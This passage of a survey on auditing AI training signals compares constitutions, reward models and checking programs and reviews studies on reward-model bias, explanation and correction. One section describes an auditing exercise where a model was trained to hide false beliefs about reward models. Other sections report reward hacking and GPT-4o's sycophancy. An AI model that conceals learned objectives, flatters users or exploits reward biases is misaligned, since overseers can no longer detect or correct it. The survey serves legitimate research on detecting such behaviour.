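| Checking program | Yes, with some training | Yes, by tracing or running the code | Look for bad outputs that pass | Yes, one test at a time |
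| Constitution | Yes | Only roughly, because the executor matters | Look for conflicts and disputed cases | Yes in the text, but models trained on it need more training |
| Reward model | No | Only by running it | Test it on chosen answers or probe its internal features | Sometimes, with possible side effects |

An equation that is easy to read can still be wrong. The expression *q*² + *p*² doesn't show whether a particular spring has friction, so an auditor needs measurements of that spring. A correct equation also helps auditors find errors in a network. For example, checking that energy stays constant revealed that the simulated water was heating itself, which the low average force error had not shown.

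A checking program can be changed with unusual precision. In the prime-number example, adding a test for 9 changes the verdict only for programs that passed the old tests and get 9 wrong. But someone reading the old tests might not notice that a test for 9 was missing.

Constitutions and reward models are hard to audit for opposite reasons. Anyone can read a constitution, but two people or models applying it can reach different verdicts. A reward model can't be understood by reading its billions of weights, but it normally gives the same answer the same score, so an auditor can test it as often as they like. Learned networks can also help with an audit. The ones behind Consistency Energy, for example, flag doubtful predictions without needing labels.

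### Turning choices into principles

The choices that developers use to fit a reward model don't come with reasons. Inverse Constitutional AI works backwards from the choices to written principles that could explain them. Kostolansky (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, tried this by grouping similar comparisons and having a language model write a principle for each group. This failed because the comparisons grouped by topic, so two comparisons about cooking might end up together even if one person chose the shorter answer and the other chose the politer one.

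Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from individual comparisons instead:

1. Propose: a language model sees two answers and the recorded choice, and suggests principles that would explain it, such as choosing the politer answer.
2. Cluster: software groups principles with similar meanings and keeps one from each group.
3. Test: a language model goes through the comparisons and decides which answer each principle favours, or that the principle doesn't apply.
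4. Filter: the method drops principles that are wrong more often than right, or that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top few.

Suppose a principle about politeness applies to 40 of 100 comparisons. If it favours the chosen answer in 30 of those 40, it scores 30 − 10 = 20. A principle that applies to only five comparisons is dropped, even if it favours the chosen answer in all five.

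Findeis and colleagues checked the final list by having a language model use it to judge comparisons that played no part in writing it. In a harder version of this test, they reversed people's choices, so that the answer they had rejected counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a list and 66% with a list derived from just 65 comparisons. On the original choices, a list made little difference because GPT-4o already tended to agree with people.

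GPT-3.5-Turbo, given the same lists, did no better than chance on the reversed choices. The principles were equally readable in both cases, so their effect depended on the model applying them. Findeis and colleagues also acknowledge that a short list loses information and that quite different lists might explain the same choices.

### The same principles with different executors

Findeis also co-authored the most detailed critique of the method, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that turning a list of principles into a decision rule takes two more things, a way to decide which answer each principle favours and a way to combine those votes into a choice. It uses the word "executor" only for the second.

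Suppose a list has three principles: prefer the more accurate answer, the more concise one and the politer one. Answer A is more accurate, while answer B is more concise and politer. A majority vote chooses B. An executor that follows the principle with the best record of predicting people's choices might choose A, if that principle is accuracy. A language model that reads the whole list could choose either, and nothing in the list determines which choice is right.

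Clifford and colleagues compared the answers chosen by a language-model judge and a majority vote using the same principles, across three datasets of people's choices and six sets of language models. The two methods agreed 73% of the time, about halfway between the 50% expected from two coin flips and full agreement.

Different models also interpreted individual principles differently, as the judges of Anthropic's 2023 rules did. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time. A single model agreed with itself 81% of the time when it repeated the task, so most of the disagreement between models might remain even if they all interpreted the principles the same way. Many of the principles seem too vague for one model to apply consistently.

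Clifford and colleagues improved their principles by discarding weak candidates early and having a model rewrite middling ones, using examples where each principle had succeeded and failed. This raised agreement between the judge and the majority vote to 78%, but agreement between different models hardly changed.

After the rewriting, majority voting was also almost as accurate as the judge. The paper's abstract gives 66% for transparent executors and 67% for the judge. In the detailed results, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 60.7% to 64.6% for majority voting and from 64.5% to 65.5% for the judge. The researchers had picked the principles that worked best together under majority voting, which may have raised its accuracy. Still, a developer who publishes the voting rule along with the principles may lose only about a point of accuracy.

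A combination rule also has to be easy to read. Clifford and colleagues tried decision trees, which check one principle at a time and branch according to the result. A small tree is easy to follow, but it can't reproduce a majority vote among many principles. They prove that an exact tree for 29 principles would need at least 2¹⁴, or 16,384, endpoints, even though a majority vote is simple to describe in words. Single trees had the lowest accuracy of the executors they tested.

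A readable list therefore doesn't specify when each principle applies, how much weight it has or what happens when principles conflict. A language-model judge fills these gaps with its own preferences, so some of the accuracy comes from the judge and not the list. Even with the judge, the lists failed to reproduce about a third of people's choices. Some of those choices may have been inconsistent, but an auditor still can't assume that the list explains the data.

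### Asking people for their reasons

Inverse Constitutional AI infers people's reasons from their choices, and it can get them wrong. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, in nonsense words, that there is a flurk in their glooben. One answer says the chatbot doesn't speak that language and asks for English. An annotator preferred the other, which politely asks what the two words mean. A model given only the choice might infer that people like longer and more detailed answers, but the reason the annotator wrote down was that the first, shorter answer was dismissive and a little snarky.

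Grounded Constitutional AI takes half of its principles from the reasons people wrote when comparing answers, and half from a survey that asked people what rules AI should follow. The survey matters because some important principles rarely come up when people compare ordinary answers. For example, words related to fairness appeared in 11.5% of the survey responses but only 0.7% of the written reasons.

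Bell and colleagues showed 51 people one ten-principle constitution from each method. For personal use, 41 preferred the grounded constitution and 10 preferred the one from Inverse Constitutional AI. When a separate group of 50 people rated principles one at a time, the grounded ones did no better, and they did slightly worse on fairness. The first group seems to have judged each constitution by what it covered as a whole.

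The survey doesn't show that asking for reasons made the difference, because the grounded constitution also contained principles from the survey of values, and people preferred it in all 70 responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness. A fairer test of written reasons would leave the survey principles out. An auditor of a reward model also needs to know whether a constitution accurately describes the choices behind it, and people's approval can't show that.

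### Opening up a reward model

A reward model is easier to read if it gives a separate score for each named criterion. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, built one with ten safety rules, covering matters such as privacy and discrimination. A large language model first rated about 70,000 pairs of answers on each rule. The reward model learned to imitate those ratings, and a fixed formula combines its ten scores:

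weight of a rule = e^(−*H*/2) / sum of e^(−*H*/2) over all the rules

Here *H* is the entropy of the rule's ratings, which is high when they are spread evenly over the possible scores. If the only two rules had entropies of 0.5 and 1.5, their weights would be 62% and 38%. Li and colleagues chose this formula because rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting which answer people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another.

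The formula gives the largest weight to a rule that scores every answer the same, because its entropy is zero, even though such a rule can never favour one answer over another. An auditor can at least see that weight and question it. An auditor can also see that an answer lost points for privacy, but not why the network gave it a low privacy score. Splitting the reward replaces one opaque judgement with ten smaller ones, and a language model's reading of the rules still determines what each score means.

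An alternative is to leave the reward model as it is and have another model explain its scores. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests such explanations by rewriting answers. If the explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to step-by-step instructions, adding steps to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing them from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. When GPT-4o wrote the explanations, only 35–38% passed both tests. When the explanations came from models trained on the results of such tests, 38–48% passed both.

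Some failures may come from clumsy rewrites, but these figures are a good reason not to trust an explanation just because it sounds plausible. The trained explanations were much better at predicting which answer the reward model had preferred, with 82–92% accuracy. This task is easier because the explainer had access to which answer had scored higher when it wrote the explanation.

Using the explanations that passed testing, He, Wu and colleagues found six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including ones for padding and overly polished language. When they trained the model on examples where the worse answer had these features, its accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised accuracy to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing the biases.

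### Removing one bias at a time

Auditors can also look for biases in a reward model's internal features. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues examined five reward models using pairs of answers that differed in one respect (*One Bias After Another*, 2026). To study doubt, they compared each answer with and without an opening that expressed uncertainty. Much as HARVE does, they averaged the differences in internal features to find a direction for doubt, then removed that direction before the model calculated its score.

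All five models preferred a wrong answer stated confidently to the same wrong answer stated with doubt. When the correct answer expressed doubt, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Removing the direction greatly reduced this bias. It also worked for length bias. Some recent models, whose developers had tried to remove the usual bias towards long answers, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

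The method didn't work well for flattery or for favoring the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues think these biases are too entangled with other features for a single direction to capture them. *BiasReducer* (2026) also edits a reward model along directions for named attributes, and selects which attributes to correct for each new dataset. This avoids retraining, but people still have to list the attributes.

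A correction can reduce the bias it targets but cause another. If longer answers usually contain more caveats, a reward for length also encourages caveats, and removing that reward may make the policy overconfident. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a small language model trained with a length penalty. The model's answers became shorter, but they also became more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty caused neither problem.

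The length penalty was a written rule with one term, so a person could read it and calculate its value for any answer. But this would not have let them predict the overconfidence, which came from how the rule combined with a learned reward.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the correction worked. A real improvement, a switch to another bias and an overcorrection can all give the same results, even if the auditor knows the true reward for every answer in the set. The differences appear only in the new answers a policy produces after the change. So an auditor has to optimise a policy against the corrected model and measure several features of its answers, not only the one the developer meant to fix. The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported with enough evidence to rule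 out a switch to another bias or an overcorrection.

### Searching for hidden objectives

A training signal is harder to audit when auditors have only a model that has already learned from it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise that tested this. Its organisers trained a language model to believe 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, such as that recipes score higher with chocolate in them, even when it is inappropriate, and then trained the model to hide these beliefs. Teams of auditors had to work out what it had learned, and some failed even after tens of hours.

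Anyone with the list of 52 claims could read it in a few minutes. The difficulty was in recovering it from the model's behaviour and weights.

Kocher and colleagues developed a tool that speeds up the search by comparing the trained model with the version before training. It runs both models on ordinary text and records which possible next words rose most in probability at each point, and the words that keep appearing are clues. On an open copy of the 2025 model, the tool found words related to at least a third of the 52 claims, including "chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements.

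An auditor can use these words to decide where to look, but not to work out what the model believes. For example, the tool also found "math". The hidden claim was that reward models score answers to maths questions higher when the answers reassure the user that maths can be difficult, and few people would guess that from one word. The researchers could match words to claims because they already had the list of claims. An auditor would also need the earlier version of the model, which outsiders often can't access.

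### How well a specification predicts behaviour

Published text predicts trained behaviour best when a rule is specific and doesn't conflict with another. There is some evidence that changing the text changes the behaviour. Bell and colleagues trained one small model on each of their two constitutions and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers judged that the model trained on the grounded constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other model. The two models scored almost identically on a general knowledge test.

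In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies' models follow the rules those companies publish. They wrote 20 prompts for each rule and had a model from the same company judge the answers. Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These figures can't rank the companies, because each had different rules. They also don't measure compliance in everyday use, because the researchers chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad answers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

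Compliance also doesn't prove that a model learned its behaviour from the text. Anthropic's models followed OpenAI's rules more closely overall than OpenAI's own models did. The clearest evidence that OpenAI's text influenced its models came from a rule that refusals should usually be one sentence long and never preachy. OpenAI's models mostly followed it, while most other models gave long refusals with commentary. Few companies would arrive at such a specific rule independently, so following it is better evidence of the text's influence than following a general rule about being helpful.

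Some apparent violations were due to the judges' mistakes or the wording of the rules. Under one OpenAI rule, a model should try to prevent imminent harm, but should also give only generic advice and admit its lack of expertise. The judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues point out that CPR would prevent harm, so the judges had applied the rule's narrow wording and missed its purpose.

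Training can also make a model break a rule whose meaning is clear. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification. According to Ahmed and colleagues, OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted different feedback signals. The specification doesn't include those weightings, so nobody could have predicted the change from it.

The text is least informative when its principles conflict. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that annotators and training algorithms then have a lot of discretion in choosing between them. In their stress test of model specifications, Zhang and colleagues looked for such conflicts by finding requests on which models disagreed. They checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec. All five models broke the specification on 0.7% of the requests where they behaved most alike and 9.7% of those where they differed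 most.

If five models give very different answers and all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows the rules. For some requests with both dangerous and legitimate uses, refusing violated the principle of assuming good intentions, and helping violated the safety rules. But the models could share a fault unrelated to the text of the rules, so a person needs to read each case.

The three language models that judged compliance often disagreed too, with any two reaching the same verdict 68–77% of the time. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot provided one. One judge accepted this because the curriculum contained nothing false. Another rejected it because leaving out established science conflicted with the rule on factual accuracy. Both judges had the complete specification, which doesn't state whether an omission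 counts as an inaccuracy.
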